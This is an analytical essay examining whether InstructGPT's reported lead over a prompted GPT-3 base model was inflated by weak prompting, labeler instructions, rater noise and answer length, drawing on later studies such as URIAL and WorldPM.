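For the standard language tests, the researchers cut every generated answer at the first line break. That works for one-line answers but would cut off a story or a list after its first line. For the human evaluation, they report no stopping rule beyond a maximum length of about 1,000 tokens, so we can't tell how many of GPT-3's losses came from good answers followed by useless text.

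### Finding examples for each request

Later base models that researchers put more effort into prompting can help estimate how a better-prompted GPT-3 might have performed. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave a base model access to about as many demonstrations as OpenAI had used for supervised fine-tuning, but put them in the prompt instead of training on them.

Han used Llama-2 13B, an open-weight base model from Meta. He took 9,716 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. For each test request, a search program found the most similar prompts and placed them and their answers before the request, with the most similar last. About nine examples fit. The program stopped the model as soon as it began to write another question. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI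 model, on 300 requests with five answers each.

Without examples, the base model won 11.4% of the time. With examples Han picked at random, it won 62.9%, and with the retrieved ones, 78.4%. Llama-2-chat 13B, which Meta tuned with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, won 84.1%. In log-odds, the random examples closed 69% of the gap between the base and chat models, and the retrieved examples 90%.

Retrieving examples to suit the request, instead of choosing them at random, improved results by 15.5 percentage points. This matters because OpenAI used one prefix for every request. A prefix that someone has worked on for an hour should beat a random selection, but it can't suit a request for rap lyrics and a request for a list of course titles equally well.

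Han's result is less impressive than it first looks, for two reasons. The base model was imitating answers by GPT-3.5-turbo, a strong tuned model, so the prompt supplied some of what tuning would have taught. And against ChatGPT, a tougher opponent, the prompted base model won or drew 38% of the time and the chat model 58%, which widened the gap between them from 6 points to 20.

The third concerns GPT-3 in particular. Han repeated the test with the older Llama-1 13B, whose context window of 2,048 tokens was about the size of GPT-3's. Only three retrieved examples fit in the space he had set aside, and the win rate was 36.7%. Llama-1 had also had less pretraining, so we can't say how much of the drop was due to the smaller window. But the best prompting of 2023 may not have worked as well on GPT-3, a model from 2020.

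### Three examples with the right manner

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by asking which tokens tuning changes. They had a tuned model answer a request, always choosing its most likely token. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how the base model ranked that token.

A position counted as unshifted if the token was also the base model's first choice, marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Across 1,000 requests to Llama-2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" or the "Thank" of "Thank you for reaching out", and words for refusing or warning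 about risks. Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted, and the two models agreed more as the answer went on.

Lin and colleagues see this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it a way of talking to users. But the measurement favors the base model a little, because at every step the base model continues an answer that the tuned model has begun, never its own earlier text. If the tuned model has written "Thank you for asking! The", most of the difficulty is already over, because the text is clearly an answer. On its own, the base model might have asked a second question instead.

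Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, make a comparison to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to know which of the other moves to change. A single stylistic token, such as an opening "Sorry", can determine whether the user gets any help.

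The better test is whether prompting can supply what the tokens suggest is missing. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which stays the same for every request. It contains general rules for a helpful and harmless assistant and three worked examples. The examples cover renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money (the answer is a refusal that includes other steps to take). Each answer opens with a greeting, and the first two include a numbered list.

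GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to another 200. The results below for Llama-2 7B are averages of GPT-4's five ratings and exclude safety.

| How the model was set up | Average of five ratings |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple template, no examples | 3.16 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.42 |
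| Base model, retrieved examples | 4.03 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.34 |
| Chat version, tuned with RLHF | 4.36 |

The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B, when prompted with URIAL, did slightly better than the official tuned versions. Lin and colleagues also had people compare pairs of answers, and these human choices agreed with the GPT-based ratings 87.8% of the time.

The row with plain examples is the most relevant to GPT-3's prefix. Showing the base model a few correct but basic answers raised its average rating by about a quarter of a point, while three carefully styled answers and some rules raised it by more than a point. A contestant with one hour to write two prefixes could easily have settled on plain examples. However, the styled examples may have raised the ratings partly by making the base model sound like the chatbots familiar to GPT-4. The rating for factual accuracy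 also rose, from 3.14 to 4.16, which suggests that URIAL changed more than the tone, provided that GPT-4 can rate accuracy separately from tone.

### Newer tuned models pull ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to. They used MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the requests in Lin and colleagues' test. The first-turn scores are the most comparable to the InstructGPT study, because labelers there saw single replies.

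| Model | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 |

Lin and colleagues had also used the first two models, the only ones for which prompting matched tuning on the first turn. For the other models, the tuned version scored higher, usually by a point or more. From Llama-2 70B to Llama-3 70B, the tuned score rose by 1.59 points, while the score with URIAL rose by only 0.10. Either Meta's tuning had improved a great deal, or URIAL failed to bring out what the newer base model had learned, or both. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

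The prompted models fell much further behind on the second turn, where GPT-4's base version scored 5.04 and the tuned version 9.03. Part of this gap came from the prompt, since URIAL's examples show only single replies. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. An apparent limit of a base model may therefore disappear with a more suitable prompt.

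Their search for better examples was a larger version of OpenAI's contest. They tried each of 100 high-quality examples as a fourth after URIAL's three and kept the one that gave the best score. Adding it raised Llama-3.1 8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, closing half of the remaining gap to the tuned version. Two more examples raised it to 7.81. Because they chose the examples by MT-Bench score, some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. But the prompt with one added example also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a separate test, from 7.28% to 8.61%.

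Adding more randomly chosen examples helped less. Gains leveled off after between 10 and 30 examples, and even the best prompts scored below the official tuned versions. For Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples gave almost identical first-turn scores up to about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning continued to improve. For Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompts.

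The first few dozen of OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations probably taught GPT-3 little beyond what a good prefix could have shown it. The rest, and the rankings, could have added something that no prefix of reasonable length would supply. If so, prompting GPT-3 better would have lowered the 71% preference rate, but probably not to 50%.

### Three rules instead of training

Hewitt and colleagues found that a base model can improve a lot without seeing any examples of an answer. They wrote a small program with three rules and combined it with Llama-2 7B at every token:

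p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of 15 fixed tokens, including "I" and "should", which the base model often used when wrongly refusing a request. The third penalizes any token that has already appeared in the answer.

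They compared the outcome with the same base model fine-tuned on 1,030 examples. A language model judged the answers, and they measured the results with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Win rate against the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule for ending | 10.4% |
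| Without the penalty for repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |

Removing the rule for ending responses reduced performance the most, so a sizable part of the improvement came from stopping at the right point. The rules contain no facts and no understanding of what a request means, so the base model must already have had a good deal of both, and something much simpler must have been preventing it from answering.

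However, the rules are much less effective than a good prompt or proper training. Their win rate was only 24.4% against a model with light tuning and no RLHF. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the paper's three sample answers, about how to play kickball, to be really good.

They also trained the base model on the 1,030 answers without the requests, so that it learned what answers look like but not which request each one belongs to. The resulting model won 43.3% of the time against the model trained on both requests and answers. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when the examples were given in the prompt. Llama-3.1 8B had a first-turn score of 6.83 when shown URIAL's three answers without their questions, close to its 6.95 with the questions.

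Another of Hewitt and colleagues' measurements helps explain why this works. They took pairs of requests and checked whether a model, given one request, assigned a higher probability to that request's answer than to the other's. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the fine-tuned model 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as another request, than to any answer.

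### How much further could a better prefix have gone?

Where experiments report win rates, we can compare their methods with OpenAI's prefix by calculating what share of the base model's log-odds deficit each one removed.

| Base model and method | Win rate before and after | Tuned model's win rate | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, one prefix (Ouyang and colleagues) | 15% → 29% | 50% | 48% |
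| Llama-2 7B, three rules (Hewitt and colleagues) | 2.4% → 24.4% | 50% | 69% |
| Llama-2 13B, random examples (Han) | 11.4% → 62.9% | 84.1% | 69% |
| Llama-2 13B, retrieved examples (Han) | 11.4% → 78.4% | 84.1% | 90% |

The first two rows compare the base model directly with the tuned model, so a 50% win rate would mean they were equally preferred. In Han's rows, both models were compared with text-davinci-003.

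If a better prefix had closed 69% of GPT-3's gap instead of 48%, InstructGPT would have won about 63% of the time. If it had closed 90%, InstructGPT would have won about 54% of the time. These figures are only illustrations. Labelers judged GPT-3, while language models judged the others, and the tuned opponents ranged from a light fine-tune to a full RLHF model. Gains in win rate also count for more on the log-odds scale when a model starts out losing almost every comparison, and GPT-3 started less far behind than either Llama model.

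Still, 48% looks low for what prompting can achieve, and spending just two hours on the prompt is a plausible reason. The 71% probably overstates InstructGPT's lead over a very well-prompted GPT-3, perhaps by several points. It is less likely that better prompting would have erased the lead.

### Base models that have read chatbots

These arguments rely on evidence from base models from 2023 and later, whose pretraining may have differed from GPT-3's in a way that matters. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, before chatbot answers had spread across the web. A model that saw many such answers during pretraining has had a kind of informal instruction tuning. It may answer bare requests more readily and respond more strongly to a few examples because it recognizes the format.

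Hewitt and colleagues observe that it is also becoming common to add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, which would make their own results less surprising. They therefore repeated the experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker base model whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. The base model won 4.7% of the time against its fine-tuned version. After training on answers alone, it won 43.7%, nearly the same as Llama-2. That result therefore doesn't require deliberately added instruction data, although chatbot text could still have entered OLMo's training data by accident.

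Milička and colleagues considered this problem when choosing their models. They describe OpenAI's davinci-002, the later replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, as relatively "clean", and compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests. They say nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the output of other language models. Outsiders can't check this because the developers don't disclose all their data, so it remains unclear how much chatbot text the data contains or how far it changes a model's behavior.

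In their experiment, unlike in the InstructGPT comparison, the tuned models were the ones that needed careful prompting. Each model had to continue a human-written text from its first 500 words. The base models did so without any instructions. The tuned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, and would summarize it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. Leaving out that instruction would produce a lopsided win for the base model.

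The evidence is firmer for a related kind of contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning improved a model's benchmark scores even though the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so this should only happen if the base model had already seen certain kinds of data. He calls such contamination a substantial confounding variable in many early reinforcement learning studies that started from the Chinese open-weight models Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

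*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, found benchmark test data in widely used pretraining collections and concluded that programs that select "high-quality" web pages probably increase its share. These programs might also increase the share of chatbot answers, because those are usually tidy and explanatory, but the report's experiments dealt with benchmark data and don't test this.

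If a researcher repeated the InstructGPT comparison with a recent model, chatbot text in the pretraining data would make the base model perform better. The measured benefit of tuning would shrink, because pretraining would already have provided part of it. The same text would make estimates of what GPT-3 could have done in 2022 too high if they were based on recent models. If Llama-2 or Mistral needed only three examples because they had already been trained on thousands of similar answers, a prefix as good as URIAL would have helped GPT-3 less than it helped them.

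## Did the labelers and their instructions favor the tuned model?

The roughly 40 contractors whose rankings helped train InstructGPT also judged it against GPT-3, which looks circular. A model trained on one team's preferences should win when that team judges it, even if nobody else prefers its answers.

The labelers' preferences also partly reflected those of OpenAI's researchers. As part of a screening test, Ouyang and colleagues had candidates rank several answers to customers' prompts and measured how often they agreed with the researchers, loosely applying a cutoff of 75%. They also tested how well candidates spotted sensitive text and how they answered sensitive prompts. The labelers they hired followed detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences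 as well as the labelers'.

### Labelers who produced no training data

The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of one team. The held-out labelers came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, so they had not been selected for agreeing with the researchers. Their preference is therefore also good evidence that the screening did not produce InstructGPT's advantage.

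The researchers ran a similar test on the reward model. They split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested how well they predicted the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time for the group left out, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups they had trained on. (An appendix swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing fell by about one eighth, from 22.4 to 19.6 points, and most of what they had learned also applied to other labelers.

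This second test is weaker evidence than the first. All five groups had passed the same screening and could use the same chat room, so any taste the whole team shared would look like a general human preference. Reinforcement learning also reinforces whatever raises the score, so the quirks in that last eighth could affect the tuned model more than their share suggests. The held-out labelers' choices would have revealed such an effect, because they judged the finished models directly.

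Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time and held-out labelers 77.3 ± 1.3%. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the held-out labelers were better judges. Agreement depends on the answers, and any two people will agree more often if one of the answers is hopeless. In fact, if labelers prefer one model 85% of the time and there are no ties, two of them should agree on at least

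0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

of comparisons, and on more if some prompts are more clear-cut than others. The training labelers' 72.6% therefore probably includes closer contests than InstructGPT against GPT-3.

The held-out labelers are still a narrow group to generalize from, because they did the same kind of paid work for the same vendors as the training labelers. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Of the 19 training labelers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Some developers now use more annotators. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, gives an average of 65 for an evaluation of 800 prompts. Using more annotators limits any one person's influence but doesn't reduce the influence of the instructions they all follow.

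### Rules written for an assistant

The InstructGPT study mentions no separate instructions for the held-out labelers, so they presumably followed the same ones as the other labelers. If those instructions favored InstructGPT, both groups would have favored it.

The opening rules for the final evaluation are fair to GPT-3. They allow a customer to specify a task with an instruction, with examples, or by starting the desired text. If the prompt is "There once was a wise frog named Julius", a labeler can assume the customer wants the story continued. GPT-3 should therefore not have lost points for continuing a text when that was the task.

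OpenAI's definition of a helpful answer suits a tuned model better. OpenAI wanted clear answers to the question the customer meant to ask, even if the customer worded it badly. If a request is too confusing, the model should ask for clarification. Answers shouldn't ramble, run too long, or repeat information from the question. GPT-3 could break these rules just by failing to stop, as in the example about eating socks. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to consider which output they would rather receive from a "customer assistant" trying to help them with the task.

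That standard is reasonable for most customers, who did want help. It fits less well when a customer wanted something other than an assistant. For example, Marv, the sarcastic chatbot in one of the sample prompts, is supposed to be unhelpful. If one model kept up the sarcasm and the other answered politely, a labeler who applied the borderline rule too literally could reward the wrong one. The whole standard is a confound for the claim that tuning made the model more capable, because it rewards manners as well as ability.

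OpenAI changed the labeling rules between training and testing, so labelers judged InstructGPT partly by priorities that its training had not used. This complicates a simple version of the circularity charge. When labelers ranked answers for the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, though they could still favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

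The change could sometimes have helped GPT-3. If it responded to a prompt with a list of further requests, the list would contain no false statements, so labelers following the new rules could rank it above a helpful-looking answer that was wrong. But the two sets of rules probably led labelers to the same choice on most prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness seldom conflict in a request for book recommendations, and an answer that ignores the request is unhelpful under either set of rules. Putting truthfulness first may also have favored InstructGPT, which made up facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks based on a supplied text.

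Labeling instructions can be more neutral. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of how assistants use what they remember about a user. Participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't suggest that a more personalized answer was better. If OpenAI had given half of its held-out labelers equally neutral instructions, comparing the halves would have shown how much its own instructions contributed to the 85%.

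### Guessing what the customer wanted

Labelers had to infer what customers wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers could have guessed wrong. Labelers marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear, but this figure probably leaves out many prompts that seemed clear and could have meant several things.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of them (53%) needed more context. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. People also find it hard to put such context into words. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent predicted people's choices less accurately from prompts they wrote themselves, which averaged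 239 characters, than from AI-written prompts, which averaged 1,546.

A labeler who doesn't know what a customer needs has to rely on general signs of quality, such as clarity and a pleasant tone. Random errors would only add noise to the comparison, but relying on these signs could consistently favor a tuned model. To test how context affects raters' judgments, Malaviya and colleagues wrote follow-up questions and answers for each query, covering details such as a traveler's budget and favorite activities, and showed them to only some raters. The raters compared answers from three pairs of models. For each pair, three people judged each of 100 queries in each condition.

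When raters saw the context, the share of their stated reasons that concerned surface features such as style, tone and length fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points across human and AI raters. Human raters also agreed with each other 3 to 5 points more often, although most of those increases were not statistically significant. But when only the raters saw the context, and the models had answered without it, human raters still preferred the same model in all three pairs. For example, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it.

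When the models saw the context too, the winner changed in two of the three pairs, but the raters were then judging different answers. AI raters were less stable than human raters, and adding context changed their verdict on the same answers from a 53% to 39% win for Gemini to a 54% to 46% win for GPT-4o. Giving raters more information can therefore change which model wins, but the human results give little reason to think it would have reversed a lead as large as InstructGPT's. All six models in the experiment were tuned, so it doesn't show how context would affect a comparison with a base model.

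Labelers skipped prompts that were too unclear, which could bias the result if GPT-3 would have done relatively well on them, but the effect is probably small. If labelers skipped 8% of the prompts and would have split evenly on them, InstructGPT's win rate over all prompts would have been 82% instead of 85%. Even if GPT-3 had won every skipped prompt, InstructGPT would have won 78%. Evaluators still set some prompts aside. For example, the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, include flags for tasks that need fluency in another language or abilities models may lack.

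### When the author of the prompt is the judge

The most direct way to avoid guesswork is to let the person who wrote the prompt choose the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares such votes with third-party judgments. For each of two pairs of models, graduate students judged the same answers as the website's visitors had in 160 votes, without knowing which model had written each one.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | First expert | Second expert |
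|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The students who judged other people's prompts picked the same winner as the visitors who wrote them, but by a wider margin, with a difference of roughly 0.4 to 1.0 in log-odds. If outside judges generally exaggerate a stronger model's lead, the 85% for InstructGPT overestimates how often customers themselves would have chosen it. But the students were also told to check facts with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The researchers attribute most of the extra disagreement between visitors and students to visitors making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. The wider margin may therefore come from the instructions and have little to do with who wrote the prompt.

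*VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar check for models that answer questions about images. When ties are left out, users and experts agreed 72% of the time, slightly less than the 77% agreement among experts. Guessing another person's satisfaction can be harder. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. When neither annotator called a tie, they agreed 65% of the time.

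None of those studies included a base model. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) did include one in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, and they collected ratings from the people who used the models. They tested Davinci (the base GPT-3), TextDavinci (an instruction-tuned version) and TextBabbage (a much smaller tuned model). In one task, people wrote their own queries to a model for help answering quiz questions. In another, they edited summaries that a model had drafted. Raters who had not used the models judged whether a sample of the drafts was consistent with the original articles.

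| Model | Users' rating of its help with the quiz (1–5) | Users' rating of its help with summaries (1–5) | Third parties: summaries consistent with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci (tuned) | 4.60 | 4.20 | 65% |
| TextBabbage (small, tuned) | 3.84 | 3.40 | 89% |
| Davinci (base) | 3.52 | 3.80 | 57% |

The quiz ratings resemble OpenAI's result on a small scale. People found a small tuned model more helpful than the large base model, even though they had written the queries themselves and were not following OpenAI's rules. So the preference for tuned models does not come only from third-party judging.

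For summaries, however, outside raters found TextBabbage's by far the most consistent with the articles, while the people who edited them rated TextBabbage below Davinci, though that difference could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found that TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles than the other models did. A copied passage is unlikely to contradict its source, but it may be a poor starting point for a summary. Relying on the outside raters would have overstated how useful the small tuned model was for this task.

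In a third task, writing metaphors, the difference was reversed. Users rated TextDavinci's and Davinci's help almost equally (4.21 and 4.17), but outside raters gave higher marks to the sentences written with Davinci (88% to 78%). None of these differences was significant. The study shows no sign of a general tendency for third parties to favor tuned models.

Users rated TextDavinci above Davinci by 1.08 points for the quiz, 0.40 for summaries and 0.04 for metaphors. Davinci's prompts included worked examples for summaries and metaphors but not for the quiz. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that a base model does much worse against a tuned model when the prompt has no examples.

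### One labeler per comparison

Most comparisons had only one judge, and individual judgments are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time, not much above chance, if they had called it "slightly better". Judges also disagree with each other, and in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators all gave the same label to only about a quarter of the items.

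Random errors of this kind would make InstructGPT's lead look smaller. Suppose that InstructGPT deserves to win a share q of comparisons, and that labelers pick the wrong answer with probability e, whichever model wrote it. The measured win rate is then

W = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With e = 10%, a measured 85% means that InstructGPT would have won about 94% of the time without labeling errors. But errors can also favor one model. If tired labelers tend to choose the more fluent answer without checking it, they will make more errors in InstructGPT's favor, and hiring more labelers with the same habit won't remove that bias.

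For estimating an overall win rate, judging more prompts once each is usually a better use of money than judging fewer prompts several times, but it doesn't show where people disagree. With OpenAI's single labels, an 85% win rate could mean either that nearly everyone prefers InstructGPT on 85% of prompts or that 85% of people prefer it on every prompt.

### Recognizing a model by its style

OpenAI's labeling screen identified answers by letters instead of model names, but after ranking a few hundred answers, a labeler could probably guess which ones came from a base model. Lee and colleagues prompted each model with "I have a cat" and sampled five replies. All five from TextDavinci included a request for the cat's name, while those from Davinci, the base model, included "Tell me more about your cat" and "This sentence is false."

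Recognizing a model matters only if it changes the labeler's judgment, for example because labelers expect the newer model to be better or believe that OpenAI wants it to win. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Anonymous voting on Chatbot Arena prevents people from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, but voters can still recognize a familiar style.

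The training labelers were especially exposed to this problem. They would have been familiar with InstructGPT's manner, including its learned habit of hedging, from their work on the training data, and perhaps it looked correct to them. The held-out labelers had done none of that work and still preferred InstructGPT about as often, so familiarity from the training work can't explain much of the preference for InstructGPT. However, the held-out labelers may also have learned to recognize the models during the evaluation.

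## How much of a preference can answer length explain?

A labeler who can't tell exactly what a customer needs may assume a longer answer is more thorough. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2020, two years before InstructGPT, and estimated how much of a model's win rate came from length.

### Setting the lengths equal

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Labelers compared each model's summary with a reference summary that the original poster had included in the post. The result resembled InstructGPT's. Labelers preferred a 1.3B model trained with human feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

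The researchers had kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. The feedback models still learned to write longer summaries than the references, because labelers preferred them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of the two models and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In symbols, the probability that a labeler prefers A's summary to B's is

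P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = s_A − s_B + γ · ln(L_A / L_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their responses, and the length coefficient γ measures how strongly the choices depend on length. Without the last term, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose, for example, that A wins 70% of the time, its answers are 1.6 times as long as B's, and γ is 0.5. The raw log-odds are 0.85, of which length contributes 0.5 × ln 1.6 = 0.24. Correcting for length leaves 0.61, or a win rate of about 65%.

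Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7B feedback model's win rate against the references by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size. The feedback model did better than the supervised one at every length tested, so it wasn't winning only by writing more.

With a single γ, every doubling of length has the same effect on preference. This is a fair approximation for summaries between 24 and 48 tokens, but it is much less reliable for the prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote, where the right answer might be one word or a whole story.

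### Telling labelers to allow for length

OpenAI tried a different approach a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarize parts of a novel and then summarize the summaries, with a limit of 128 to 384 tokens at each step. They asked labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length, partly to keep the models from learning to fill all the space they were allowed.

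Unlike a regression, which accounts only for the number of words, this method lets labelers judge whether the extra words are useful. But it depends on labelers being able to imagine how good a summary of a given length could be, and the researchers would need a separate check to know whether the labelers succeeded.

The InstructGPT study used neither method. Ouyang and colleagues report no length-controlled win rate, although several of them had worked on both summarization studies. Labelers had a general rule against overly long or rambling answers but no target length, which would have been hard to set for such varied prompts.

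### Did InstructGPT write longer answers than GPT-3?

The tuned model wrote more in the summarization study, but it's uncertain whether InstructGPT wrote more than GPT-3. A base model often continues after it has answered, so GPT-3's text could be long even when its answer was short. The demonstrations used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning were also brief, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

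An appendix to the InstructGPT paper prints five labeler-written prompts with the human demonstration and both models' outputs. The word counts below are approximate.

| Task | Labeler's demonstration | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give two bullet points on the job market | 20 | 160 | 75 |
| Use "serendipity" in a sentence | 15 | 50 | 55 |
| Answer three questions about a news article | 55 | 30 | 40 |
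| Make a shopping list from a recipe | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Explain the "anxiety lump" in the chest | 45 | Over 200 | 100 |

On five prompts, GPT-3 wrote more than InstructGPT twice and less three times. InstructGPT wrote more than the labeler on four. The researchers picked these prompts from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks, so we can't use them to estimate the average difference in length.

These examples also show why length is hard to adjust for here. GPT-3's 160 words on the job market continue the news story, with a quotation from an economist, instead of supplying bullet points. Its 50 words on "serendipity" are three new definitions, each with another request to use the word. Extra length would hardly have made a labeler like these answers more.

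Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that one model's answers are on average twice as long as the other's. If InstructGPT's answers are longer, setting the lengths equal lowers its win rate from 85% to 80%. If GPT-3's are longer, it raises InstructGPT's win rate to 89%. If labelers applied the rule against rambling so strictly that they preferred shorter answers, γ would be negative and the two corrections would swap.

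Even a carefully estimated γ could mislead. If γ were estimated from pairs of complete, relevant answers, adjusting for length would count GPT-3's extra text as an advantage that did not lead to wins. That text is there because GPT-3 kept writing after the answer ended, which may be why it lost the comparison. For a base model that runs on like this, it would make more sense to measure length only up to the end of the answer.

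### Human preferences, and what reward models make of them

People tend to prefer longer answers. In the summarization study, labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the edited and original versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when the edit had made it longer, but 76.2% of the time when the edit had made it shorter. This difference isn't clean evidence of a bias toward length, since adding a missing fact may improve a summary more than removing a redundant phrase.

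The reward model, trained on human choices, favored length more strongly than people did. The 6.7B version preferred the longer edits 89.2% of the time, about as often as people, but the shorter edits only 66.0% of the time, so it undervalued good cuts.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found a similar exaggeration on a much larger scale. They trained reward models of up to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer forums of StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, and their votes correlated more strongly with length than with the amount of formatting. The reward models' choices correlated with length even more strongly than the votes did.

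The reason seems to be that length is easy to learn. Early in training, a model already matched the voters' choice in 82% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. As the model saw more data, its accuracy stayed about level on the first group and rose slowly on the second. Larger models and longer training both weakened the link between length and the models' choices.

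Reinforcement learning can push answers toward any feature that the reward model scores too highly. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that, on three datasets, RLHF relied on optimizing response length "to a surprising extent", and attributes much of this to reward models that respond to simple features. InstructGPT also went through RLHF, with a reward model that had only 6B parameters and about 33,000 training prompts. This gives some reason to suspect that its answers grew longer than the labelers' preferences warranted, even though the demonstrations were short.

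The effect of length on preferences also depends on who is choosing and what instructions they have. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on three other sets of preferences, with and without a correction for length and formatting. The correction made little difference for trained annotators who followed written guidelines and whose work was checked for quality. It made a substantial difference for visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote without guidelines, and for GPT-4's choices.

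OpenAI's labelers were more like the trained annotators. They had detailed instructions, and the training labelers had passed a screening test. This suggests that length influenced them less than it influences visitors to a public website, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the correction combined length with formatting and none of the tests compared a base model with a tuned one.

### When a language model is the judge

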